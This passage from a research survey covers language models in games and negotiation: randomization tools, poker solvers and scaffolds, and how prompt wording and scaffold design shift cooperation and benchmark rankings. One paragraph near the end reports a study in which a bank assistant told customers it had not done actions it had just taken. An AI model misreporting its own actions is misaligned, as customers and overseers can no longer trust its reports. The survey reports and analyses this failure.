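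By the middle of a negotiation, the informed agents identified the other side's main priorities in their reasoning with an accuracy of roughly 0.7 or more. This is weak evidence of opponent modeling, because the priorities were listed in the prompt, but it does show that the agents hadn't overlooked the list. The prompt also included guidance on using it, describing the other side's critical items as "YOUR leverage". Yet when agents conceded something they believed the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got practically the same price as sellers who didn't.

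The prompt may have encouraged this. It told both sides that reaching a deal was important and that any deal better than walking away was worth having. A seller that follows this advice and knows exactly what the buyer wants can easily close the deal by offering that. Cosentino and colleagues did not test a prompt without that advice.

Having both agents state a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the deals more efficient. When both sides knew each other's priorities, adding this planning step raised the share of negotiations that failed from 13% to 20%. That rise may be due to chance, since two runs of the same setup with no information and no plan had failure rates of 13% and 5%. Knowing each other's priorities did make deals more efficient, with or without a plan, so the information helped the pair even though it didn't reliably help the side that held it.

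A sensible plan can fail when it ignores the other side's offer. In one exchange, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car. The seller, following its own plan, offered to include the accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal was reasonable, but the seller's reply ignored the down payment and rejected the buyer's only request, the higher allowance.

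## Do calculators, randomizers and solvers bring a model closer to equilibrium play?

A scaffold can hand some steps of a game to a calculator, a random-number generator or a solver (a program that computes an equilibrium).

To play a mixed equilibrium, a player has to choose the right probability for each move and then make moves that follow those probabilities. A random-number generator helps only with the second task. A calculator can inform the choice of probabilities, for example by working out how likely a bid is to be true, but the model still has to decide what to do with the answer. A solver supplies the move probabilities directly.

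### A game that separates the two tasks

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested the two tasks separately on six recent models: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the open-weight models Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The game is asymmetric matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. The table shows their prizes (Row's first) as multiples of a base amount, where k is 2, 4 or 8.

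| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **Row plays Bottom** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

For any pair of moves, one player would do better by switching, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. A player will mix only if both moves have the same expected payoff, so each player's probabilities must make the other player indifferent between their two moves.

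Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column then earns p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p from Left and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from Right. These are equal when

2 − p = 1 + p, so p = 1/2.

Suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row earns kq + (1 − q) from Top and q + 2(1 − q) = 2 − q from Bottom. These are equal when

kq + 1 − q = 2 − q, so q = 1/k.

Raising k therefore changes how Column should play but not how Row should, even though Row gets the extra money. Column has to choose Left less often to stop Row from going for the large prize every time.

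Most people don't play this way. In an earlier experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of Row players chose Top at k = 8. The six models Foster tested, with reasoning switched on, chose it in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. Some of this resemblance to human play may come from training data, since Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 27% of the Row replies that Foster searched at k = 8.

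The models could generally work out the equilibrium. Foster read 28 replies by Gemma and Qwen at k = 4 and k = 8, and in every one the model did so correctly and then chose a single move. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

That isn't necessarily a mistake in a single game, and Foster's prompt described a one-time decision. If the opponent plays the equilibrium, both moves have the same expected payoff. Four of the six models chose Left more than 12.5% of the time when they played Column at k = 8, so Top had the higher expected payoff against them. The choice becomes risky when one model makes it for many users, because an opponent who has played against some copies can predict what the others will do.

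### Producing a stated probability

To test the second task alone, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models to choose one of two letters with a stated probability, from 1% to 99%. Whenever the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter in all 9,600 of their replies. For example, they always chose a letter that they were told to choose two thirds of the time. Luna and Nemotron chose the less likely letter only a few times.

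In runs without reasoning, a higher temperature made choices less predictable but pushed their frequencies toward 50%, whatever the target.

Showing the models their own earlier choices brought five of the six close to an even split in sequences of ten decisions at 50%, but it did not make them unpredictable. These five switched letters 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent who noticed the pattern could usually predict the next choice from the last one. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, which a fair coin would produce only about a quarter of the time (252/1,024). At unequal probabilities, Haiku, Luna, Gemini and Nemotron still chose the likelier letter almost every time. Haiku chose the less likely letter 5 times in 960 decisions, when the stated probabilities called for about 166. Gemma and Qwen chose it about half as often as they should have (361 and 348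 times in about 3,840 decisions each, instead of about 666).

### Adding a random-number generator

Foster then gave the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1, and let them decide whether to call it and how to use the number. When given stated probabilities, the models called the tool in nearly every decision and typically chose the named letter if the number was below the stated probability. Their average error fell from 15.5–18.7 percentage points to 0.9–3.0, about what chance alone would produce in samples of this size.

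In matching pennies, the models also had to choose the probabilities, and the results varied much more. Foster measured exploitability by finding the opponent's best move against half of the replies to each prompt, then calculating what that move earned against the other half. The last two columns show the opponent's gain over its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all prizes.

| Model | Top at k = 8, no tool | Top at k = 8, with tool | Row decisions using the tool at k = 8 | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
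|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 98% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 80% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 55% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 38% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 1% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 92% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

With the tool, the gains against Haiku and Luna were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other four models stayed exploitable, for two different reasons.

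Gemma used the tool to draw a number in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, where it could argue for one move because the prizes were unequal. Qwen and Gemini showed the same pattern less strongly. The opponent's gain against Gemma still fell by half, probably because of the games at k = 2. In those games, without the tool, Gemma as Row had chosen the move the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster varied the order, so the average was exactly 50%, which looked like perfect mixing.

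Nemotron used the tool but chose the wrong probabilities. As Column at k = 8, it played Left 30.6% of the time instead of 12.5%. A Row player who always chose Top against that mix would earn 8 × 0.306 + 0.694 ≈ 3.14, 68% more than the equilibrium payoff of 1.875. Gemini almost never played Left, but it was much less exploitable. Row's best reply, always playing Bottom, earns about 2.0, or 6.5% more than in equilibrium. The distance between a model's probabilities and the equilibrium is therefore a poor guide to its exploitability.

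The prompt with the tool also contained a paragraph describing it, and a mention of random numbers may be enough to make some models reason about mixing. Foster acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the description from the effect of the tool itself. Offering a tool that always returns the same number would help separate them.

When the right probabilities are known, Foster suggests putting them in the prompt along with the tool. The model would then carry out a strategy that someone else had chosen.

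### What a match against a solver measures

Poker is the usual test for solvers because it has hidden cards and its equilibrium requires bluffing with some weak hands. In two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average against any opponent if the players take equal turns in each seat.

Researchers often measure a model by how much it loses to a program that plays close to equilibrium. This test catches bad moves but not a failure to randomize, so a model that loses little may still be easy to exploit. Against an equilibrium opponent, every move that the equilibrium sometimes makes earns the same on average, so a player who always makes one of them loses nothing. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who picks at random. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), ten models played 27 games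 against the exact equilibrium. One did as well as the equilibrium, as far as the researchers could measure, but none randomized the way the equilibrium does.

### ToolPoker: a solver plus training

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* that models without tools made errors in both their facts and their moves. GPT-4o judged a king and a ten too weak to play profitably, although the hand wins about 60% of the time. It then concluded that the best decision was "to call and see the flop" but answered "fold". A calculator could have corrected its estimate of the hand, but not the mismatch between its conclusion and its move.

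Dai and colleagues' system, ToolPoker, lets Qwen2.5-7B consult a solver during a hand. A single request returns the solver's recommended move, the chance of winning and the likely range of the opponent's cards. Dai and colleagues also trained the model, so ToolPoker differs from the original Qwen2.5-7B in its weights as well as its access to a solver. They trained it first on examples of expert-style reasoning that include solver requests, and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for choosing the solver's move, using the right format and making valid requests.

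The table shows net chips over 100 games against each opponent. Leduc hold'em is a tiny version of poker played with a six-card deck, and limit Texas hold'em is a full game with fixed bet sizes. The averages cover four opponents, one of which plays close to equilibrium.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Leduc, average | Leduc, near-equilibrium opponent | Texas, average | Texas, near-equilibrium opponent |
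|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no solver | −73.0 | −68.5 | −121.6 | −101.0 |
| Trained, no solver | −44.8 | −34.0 | −77.7 | −70.2 |
| Trained, with solver | +6.9 | −3.0 | +45.0 | −5.0 |

Training without a solver removed about 30% to 50% of the losses. Training with a solver removed nearly all of the losses to the near-equilibrium opponents, and the model made a profit against the others. There is no result for the untrained model with a solver, which would show the effect of the tool alone.

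In one control experiment, Dai and colleagues kept the solver and most of the training but dropped the reward for choosing the solver's move. This version lost 58.5, 72.0 and 54.5 chips to three of the Leduc opponents, while the untrained model without a solver had lost 57.5, 73.0 and 68.5. Access to the solver helped very little when the model had not learned to follow its advice.

The training seems to have worked mainly by teaching the model to copy the solver's move. Dai and colleagues found that ToolPoker's remaining errors included describing the cards wrongly to the solver and ignoring its answer. A short program that sent the cards straight to the solver and played the recommended move would make neither mistake. Compared with such a program, the model adds a written explanation of each move.

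### PokerSkill: expert rules around a fixed model

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for language models playing two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount. The scaffold leaves the models' weights unchanged and uses no solver during play. Before each decision, ordinary code uses the cards and the betting so far to label the situation, then adds to the prompt the relevant part of a guide written by expert players.

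The code also limits the model's options by giving each hand one budget for betting and another for calling. A player who has paired the highest card on the table, for instance, can typically bet in two rounds and call in all three. Larger bets use up more of the budget. The model then chooses among the moves the code still allows.

Help with reading the cards is more useful than it sounds, because a model can misread its own hand. In an example that Li and colleagues take from an earlier benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 held a full house, three fours and two twos, but wrote that it had a king and a queen and "complete air", meaning a worthless hand.

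The opponent was GTO Wizard, a strong program that plays close to equilibrium. The table shows losses in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) per hand, with standard errors.

| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |
| The rules with no model | | −132 ± 19 |

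The scaffold cut the losses by 49% to 61%. The reduction is more than twice its standard error for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but the result for Claude Opus 4.7 is too imprecise to be sure the scaffold helped.

The last row shows a program that used the same rules and always made the first move on the list. It did as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt and better than the two Claude models. GPT-5.5 with the scaffold lost 75 less than the rules alone, so its judgment probably added something. The evidence is weaker for the Claude models, whose advantage over the rules alone was within about one and a half standard errors. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the contribution of the rules from that of the model's judgment. The list is unranked, so always taking the first move is a poor way to use it, and a slightly smarter program might close some of the gap.

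The phrase "without training or solvers" in the paper's title also needs a qualification, because solvers influenced the model indirectly through the text of the guide. The guide contains 12 tables showing how often to play each starting hand in a given situation. The experts wrote them from their knowledge of equilibrium play, which professionals learn largely by studying solvers.

### DemoEvolve: a search that moves decisions into code

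*DemoEvolve* (Che, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses an automatic search to decide how much to leave to the model, a choice that people made in *PokerSkill*. A coding agent reads the current scaffold and the logs of past games, writes a new version and tests it in a few games. The weights of the model that plays stay fixed. In the main experiments the agent also had recordings of human play, but for the bluffing game Liar's Dice it worked only from the model's own games.

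In the simpler of two versions of Liar's Dice, each player rolls three dice and hides them. The players take turns bidding on how many dice in both hands show a given face, such as "two fives". Each bid must be higher than the last, and a player can challenge the previous bid instead of bidding. The loser of the challenge loses a die.

Che and colleagues tested three pairings in both versions of the game: GPT-5.4 against itself, the small model Qwen-3.5-4B against GPT-5.4, and Qwen against itself. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as 0, the average score on new games rose from 0.392 to 0.800, and it rose in all six comparisons. When a model played itself, the opponent must have kept its original scaffold in at least some games, since two identical players would average 0.5.

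For Qwen in the simpler game, the search produced a scaffold that almost bypasses the model. Leaving out the opening bid, its rule is roughly this:

```
if chance_true(last_bid, own_dice) < 0.30: challenge
else: make the lowest legal bid with chance_true >= 0.50
```

Suppose that the player holds one five and the opponent bids three fives. The bid is true only if at least two of the opponent's three dice are fives, and the chance of that is

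3 × (1/6)² × (5/6) + (1/6)³ = 16/216 ≈ 7%,

so the code challenges. If the bid had been two fives, one more five would be enough. The chance would be 1 − (5/6)³ ≈ 42%, and the code would raise. Here the calculator and the two thresholds decide everything, and the same moves would follow from any model's weights.

The scaffold for GPT-5.4 in this game also estimates the opponent's dice from its bids, since a player who bids fives probably holds some. It then scores a challenge and every legal raise. Che and colleagues describe the scaffold as a hybrid that leaves some judgment to the model, but in their simplified version of the code, the program itself picks the highest-scoring move. In the other version of the game, GPT-5.4 can still recommend moves, but the code overrides a raise when a challenge looks clearly better.

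These scaffolds may not play close to equilibrium. A player that raises only to bids that are probably true rarely bluffs, so an opponent who knew the rule could infer a lot about the player's dice from its bids. The search rewarded winning against two models, and nobody measured how much a well-informed opponent could gain against the scaffolds.

An automatic search can also select a change that does nothing. In the card game Balatro, a search without human recordings chose a scaffold that was supposed to warn the model about a threat. The scaffold's score rose on the games used for the search and fell slightly on new ones. Che and colleagues checked 517 of the requests sent to the model and found that a programming error had left the warning out of all of them.

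### When the tool is choosing the strategy

One test is to keep the tool and replace the model with a trivial program that accepts whatever the tool returns. If the moves hardly change, the tool determined them. This would be the result for ToolPoker and for the dice scaffold for Qwen, but not for a random-number generator, because a random number contains no information about the game. The rules-only player in *PokerSkill* was a version of this test, and the gap between it and GPT-5.5 suggests that the rules narrowed the options and the model chose among them. A tool determines the play when it returns a move, or a full set of probabilities, that the model only has to pass on.

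Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, turned a poker solver's output into short written rules and put the relevant one in the prompt. The models stated a probability for each move, so the experiment tests how well they choose a strategy but not whether they can carry it out. With the rules, the average distance from the solver's probabilities fell from 0.211 to 0.100 across eight model configurations, and the models agreed with the solver on the most likely move 76.1% of the time, up from 57.2%.

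The software never showed the models the solver's answer for the hand in question, but it used that answer to choose which rule and which contrasting hands to show, so the choice of hint could reveal part of the solution. Choosing the rule without using the answer would be a stricter test of whether the models can apply solver knowledge to a new hand.

### Equilibrium play against real opponents

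Playing closer to equilibrium doesn't always improve a player's results. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Beating the Pool, Not the Game*, entered an agent that used no language model in a competition of bargaining, price negotiation and persuasion. The other players were people, AI agents and the organizers' programs. The competition scores each game by how the player's payoff ranks among past payoffs in the same role and situation.

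In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a pot, and each round of delay shrinks its value to each of them. Let m be the fraction of the value that the agent keeps after a round's delay, and o the fraction that the opponent keeps. In equilibrium, a proposer offers the other side just enough to make waiting pointless. If the agent keeps x when it proposes and the opponent keeps y when it proposes, then 1 − x = oy and 1 − y = mx, which gives

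x = (1 − o)/(1 − mo).

With m = 0.95 and o = 0.8, the formula gives the agent 0.2/0.24, or 83% of the pot, and leaves the opponent 17%. This is too little for the opponent, because Srivastava and Aqlan estimated from logged games with a known last round that a typical AI opponent this impatient wanted about 30%. If the opponent loses nothing by waiting (o = 1), the formula gives the agent nothing, which is too little for the agent, because such opponents typically accepted a little over half.

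Their agent therefore based its demands on what past players had earned, and used the equilibrium shares mainly to limit its demands and decide which offers to accept. It played 117,280 games, and their account finished 26th of 71.

The researchers replayed 4,000 logged bargaining games from each of three periods, with each opponent repeating its recorded offers. An agent that used only the equilibrium shares ranked about 25 percentile points lower than the final version, but much of that gap depends on a statistical estimate of which new offers the opponents would have accepted. In replays where the logs determined every response, the gap was about 5 to 8 points. An agent that always insisted on an even split also did worse than the final version, by 6 to 8 points in those replays. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because, for another rule that the researchers had also tested in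 live games, the replays showed roughly twice the live effect.

Equilibrium play is safe in two-player poker because whatever an opponent loses by playing badly goes to the equilibrium player. But in bargaining, an opponent who refuses a theoretically acceptable offer hurts both sides. The equilibrium-only agent ended about a third of its replayed games without a deal, while the final version almost always reached one.

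## How do scaffold effects compare with those of wording, game framing and choice of model?

A scaffold includes its prompts, so changing the wording technically changes the scaffold. But researchers usually test a memory or a solver by comparing results with and without it, while they often try only one wording. If the choice of wording affects cooperation as much as the component being tested, an experiment with a single prompt is hard to interpret.

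In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested several such choices in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The players were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model played a copy of itself and, separately, four scripts: tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and random choice. Each condition had 30 runs.

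Every prompt included a persona describing the character the model should play, a strategic player who maximizes long-term payoff, looks for exploitable patterns in the other player's moves and stays competitive. Ye and colleagues wrote this persona as plain prose, as a bulleted list and as a two-column table. In a second experiment, they kept the prose persona and described the game in standard terms, in moral language ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in the language of risk. In a third, they presented the record of past rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

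The table shows, in percentage points, the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions when a model played a copy of itself. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

| What changed | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 77.7 | 75.2 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Game framing | 3.3 | 19.3 | 9.0* | 8.8 |
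| Memory format | 2.7* | 6.2 | 13.8* | 1.0* |

For two of the models, the persona's layout had almost as large an effect as anything in the scaffold experiments. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bulleted list, a difference of 75.2 points. By comparison, Liu and colleagues found a drop of 85.4 points in their worst case when they lengthened the history window from two rounds to 80.

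The wording wasn't identical across layouts. The list and the table both put "Stay strategic and competitive" on a separate line, while the prose version reduces it to a phrase at the end of a sentence. That difference could explain why Gemini's cooperation fell by about 36 points with either the list or the table, but it can't explain GPT-5.2's results, because GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with the table.

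The framing effects are harder to trust. Moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 points, so its cooperation with the standard framing can't have been above 80.7%. Yet GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time in the persona experiment, in what looks like the same condition. Something else must have differed between the two experiments, and the unexplained gap of at least 17.5 points is nearly as large as the framing effect. The risk version also misdescribes the game by calling cooperation the safer move, since a cooperator can get 0 points in a round and a defector always gets at least 1.

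### Format and length of memory

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ye and colleagues changed the format of the record but not how much of the past it covered, so the small effects in the last row don't contradict the large effects of window length. The biggest difference they found, 13.8 points for Gemini, may also be partly due to chance, because the largest of six pairwise differences is the one most likely to be inflated by noise.

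Ye and colleagues varied the length of memory in a second simulation, which had no payoffs. For 15 rounds, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted, reposted and replied to each other. They measured how much the agents interacted with others of the same opinion, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means that they interacted with nobody else. Showing four past rounds instead of two raised this figure by 0.063 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.080 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.092 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.2. Rewriting the personas from bullet points into prose lowered it by 0.194 for GPT-5.2 and by at most 0.035 for the other three. The wording therefore had a larger effect than memory length on GPT-5.2, but a smaller one on the other models.

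### How interaction changes the size of an effect

Ye and colleagues also asked whether a change of persona format has a larger effect when two copies play each other than when the model plays a script. For each script, they take the change in the model's cooperation rate and ignore its sign, then average over the four scripts. Ignoring the sign matters, because a format that raised cooperation by 20 points against one script and lowered it by 20 against another would otherwise appear to do nothing. They calculate the same quantity for two copies playing each other and subtract:

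gap = change between copies − average change against scripts.

The gap is positive when interaction amplifies the effect and negative when interaction weakens it. When the persona changed from prose to a list, GPT-5.2's gap was 75.2 − 27.1 = 48.1 points, and DeepSeek's was 1.3 − 10.1 = −8.8 points.

| Model | Prose to list: scripts | Copies | Gap | Prose to table: scripts | Copies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
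| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | +48.1 | 58.9 | 1.2 | −57.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | +46.2 | 42.9 | 14.3 | −28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | +28.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 | +28.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | −8.8 | 5.5 | 7.7 | +2.2 |

Amplification isn't a fixed property of a model. GPT-5.2 went from strong amplification to even stronger weakening when the table replaced the list. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated almost all the time with either the prose or the table, so an experiment that used only copies would have suggested that the table made no difference. Against the four scripts, however, the table changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 59 points on average. The change against any one script can't exceed 100 points, so the table must have changed GPT-5.2's play against at least three of them. Perhaps it altered how the model treats players who defect or who can be exploited, which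 hardly matters between two copies that cooperate from the start.

The comparison also changes both players' personas when copies play each other, but only one player's when the model plays a script. This difference may account for some of the amplification, and changing the persona of only one copy would show how much.

### A story about business and a story about friends

Framing had much larger effects in an older experiment by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, which *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all long superseded, each made 300 decisions in each of four games under each of two stories. In one story, two chief executives meet on business. In the other, two friends talk and hope to reach a compromise. Each game had the same payoffs in both stories.

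| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Average rise over four games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 8.7% | 32.3% | 21.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 98.7% | 53.9 points |
| LLaMa-2 | 3.3% | 91.3% | 56.1 points |

With the business story, GPT-4 always defected in the prisoner's dilemma and always cooperated in a game where cooperation is the better move whatever the other player does, so it followed the payoffs in both. With the friends story, it cooperated at least 98.7% of the time in all four games, apparently regardless of the payoffs. That may be a sensible reading of the prompt, since people also treat friends differently from business rivals, and a story about friends who want a compromise suggests that points aren't the only goal.

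Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the cooperation rates off published charts instead of running models themselves, so the figures are approximate. Their main estimate, a rise of 30.7 points, includes a 30% reduction, which they chose as a cautious assumption, not as an estimate of chart-reading error. Without the reduction, the average rise is 43.8 points.

Newer models can also be sensitive to framing. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) uses a bluffing game in which each player holds a number from 1 to 6, claims to hold that number or a higher one, and decides which claims to challenge. The prompts presented the game as a story about claims and challenges, in academic language, or as a bare list of payoffs. GPT-4o-mini, when it held a 3 or lower, bluffed 8% of the time with the story, 67% with the academic version and 65% with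 the list. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% or 59% of the time with all three. The academic and list versions also differed from the story in ways other than framing. For example, they displayed the range of claims allowed in each round, which may have drawn attention to the room for bluffing.

### When a new scaffold changes which model looks best

The choice of model can matter as much as wording or memory. In Affonso's comparison of 25 models, cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. But a ranking of models made with one scaffold may not hold with another. In the window-length experiments, for example, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated more than Mistral-7B in the trust game with one visible round (100% versus 21.8%) but less with 80 (6.9% versus 34.8%).

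Researchers have studied this question more thoroughly in tasks without an opponent. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which describes a scaffold for small models that run on a laptop, cites findings that changing the scaffold can shift a single model's score by up to 28 points and that rankings can reverse between scaffolds.

The 28-point figure comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), which tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require web research, reading files and running code. The figure is the gap between the best and worst scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder of two sets of questions, excluding runs broken by a software defect. Counting those runs as wrong answers cuts the gap to 14 points. The defect mainly affected the two scaffolds that plan before acting, so counting the broken runs understates what those scaffolds can do, but excluding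 them leaves a different mix of attempts for each scaffold. The third scaffold also had different tools, so the 28-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

Starace predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covered ten models and seven scaffolds, weaker models' scores varied more between scaffolds on one measure of success, but not on the share of tasks with full marks.

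Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report the ranking reversals in *Finding the Right Fit*. The table shows how many of 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 each of two models solved with each of four scaffolds.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 |
| PI | 19 | 38 |

Li and colleagues counted one run per task. If the tasks are independent, a difference between two models has a standard error of 8 or 9 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra's 30-point lead in PI is much larger than that, but Claude's 8-point lead in OpenHands could be chance. The scaffold clearly changed the gap between the models, but the evidence that it reversed their order is weaker. The order also reversed on a second benchmark, TUA-Bench, where Claude led by 4 points in OpenHands and trailed by 7 in PI.

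*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026) changed the scaffold in smaller steps. Four open-weight models worked as assistants in a simulated bank with a manual of conduct rules, such as when to allow a refund. The table shows how often they handled a case correctly, over 156 cases per combination. The reviewer is a second call to the same model, used to check each message and each action that would change something at the bank.

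| Model | Fixed pipeline | Tool loop | Loop, rules only by search | Loop, long customer history | Loop with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.5% | 84.6% | 89.7% | 85.9% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.5% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 91.7% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 88.5% | 93.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.6% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 92.3% |

Qwen ranked first with the reviewer and last when it had to search for the rules. Its drop of 11.5 points is statistically clear, but its rank is uncertain because the 95% intervals of neighboring models overlap. With the reviewer, the best and worst models are only four points apart. Huyut's test of whether scaffold effects differ between models gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but does not meet the usual threshold for significance.

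Averaging over several models can hide scaffold effects. Huyut's scaffolds differed by only 4.8 points when averaged over all four models. Huyut also cites a study by David Gringras in which the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in measured safety, although individual models responded very differently. *When Agents Fail* (2026) explains that when a scaffold helps one model and hurts another, the two effects cancel in the average.

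### Unreadable replies that become moves

Some scaffold effects come from how the code handles failures. In the tests by Li and colleagues, 34 runs in PI hung on a command that never finished, because PI sets no time limit by default. OpenHands stopped 55 runs that kept repeating the same failed action. In 48 of these, the model was Kimi K3, which kept sending an edit request without the text to insert.

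A failed command in a coding task usually shows up as a failed task. In a game, the code may replace an unreadable reply with a legal move, so the failure looks like a decision. Suppose a model cooperates in a share c of its readable replies, and a share f of its replies are unreadable. The measured cooperation rate is (1 − f)c if the code records unreadable replies as defection, and (1 − f)c + f if it records them as cooperation. With c = 0.9 and f = 0.78, the same model appears to cooperate 20% of the time under the first rule and 98% under the second.

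The value of 0.78 comes from Pechon-Elkins and Chun's correction of their earlier study of seven models, which had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens. Kimi K2 Thinking often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, and the code recorded defection in 1,498 of its 1,920 prisoner's dilemma rounds. Across all models, recorded cooperation fell to 76% as the games went on, which looked like a gradual loss of trust. In the valid replies, cooperation stayed between 89% and 95%.

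In the bluffing game, the code filled in a claim of 1, which can never count as a bluff, for nearly all of Kimi K2's replies and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. This lowered the average bluffing rate across all the models, which seemed to settle near 34%. The first version of the study presented that as convergence to equilibrium, but it used the wrong equilibrium. In the game the models played, the equilibrium is to bluff two thirds of the time with a 3 or lower. In an auction, the code filled in the equilibrium bid, so a model that returned nothing appeared to bid perfectly.

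These errors also inflated other models' ratings in the bluffing game, by 43 to 176 points for those that had beaten opponents whose moves came from the code. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew their account of Kimi K2's strategic profile and their finding of a trade-off between two kinds of strategic skill.

Other studies of repeated games and negotiation use different defaults:

| Study | What the code does with an unreadable reply | How often |
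|---|---|---|
| Hishiki and colleagues, spatial prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates and stays in place | 0.006% of decisions with personalities, under 0.7% without |
| Ye and colleagues, prisoner's dilemma | Retries once, then defects | Not stated with the rule |
| Andric, negotiation with notes | Opposes | At most 5.3% of turns in any combination in the main experiment |

Hishiki and colleagues' defaults can hardly have affected their results, because failures were so rare. In an earlier paper, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), Ye and colleagues call defection a conservative default because it avoids discarding the game. But defection isn't neutral when the other player can retaliate. If one persona format produced more unreadable replies than another, the default would make that format look less cooperative.

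Andric checked how much the default mattered by changing every filled-in move to CONCEDE, the one most favorable to agreement, and classifying the outcomes again. Among the main combinations without notes, this added at most three agreements in any set of 15 negotiations, while the same models with notes reached agreement in 13 to 15. Because this check only relabels the log, it can't show how the other parties would have replied to a real concession.

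A scaffold can make a model appear deceitful even when the code records every action correctly. In 26% of the rule violations in Huyut's bank, the assistant told the customer that it had not done something it had just done. The rate was highest, 41%, in the fixed pipeline, where the model writes its list of actions before its message to the customer. In several cases the model listed a forbidden withdrawal and then corrected its date calculation halfway through the message. The scaffold gave it no chance to change the list, so the customer received a false statement.

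## Can a strategy be attributed to the model itself?

A strategic disposition is a lasting tendency, such as cooperativeness or aggression, that an observer attributes to a player across situations. Scaffold effects make it hard to attribute one to a language model. GPT-5.2 cooperated with a copy of itself in 98% of rounds under one persona layout and 23% under another, so calling it a cooperative model is at best incomplete. The weights might still carry a disposition that some scaffolds reveal and others distort. One could also attribute the strategy to the weights and scaffold together, or define the disposition as how the model's behavior changes from one scaffold to another.

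### Dispositions in the weights

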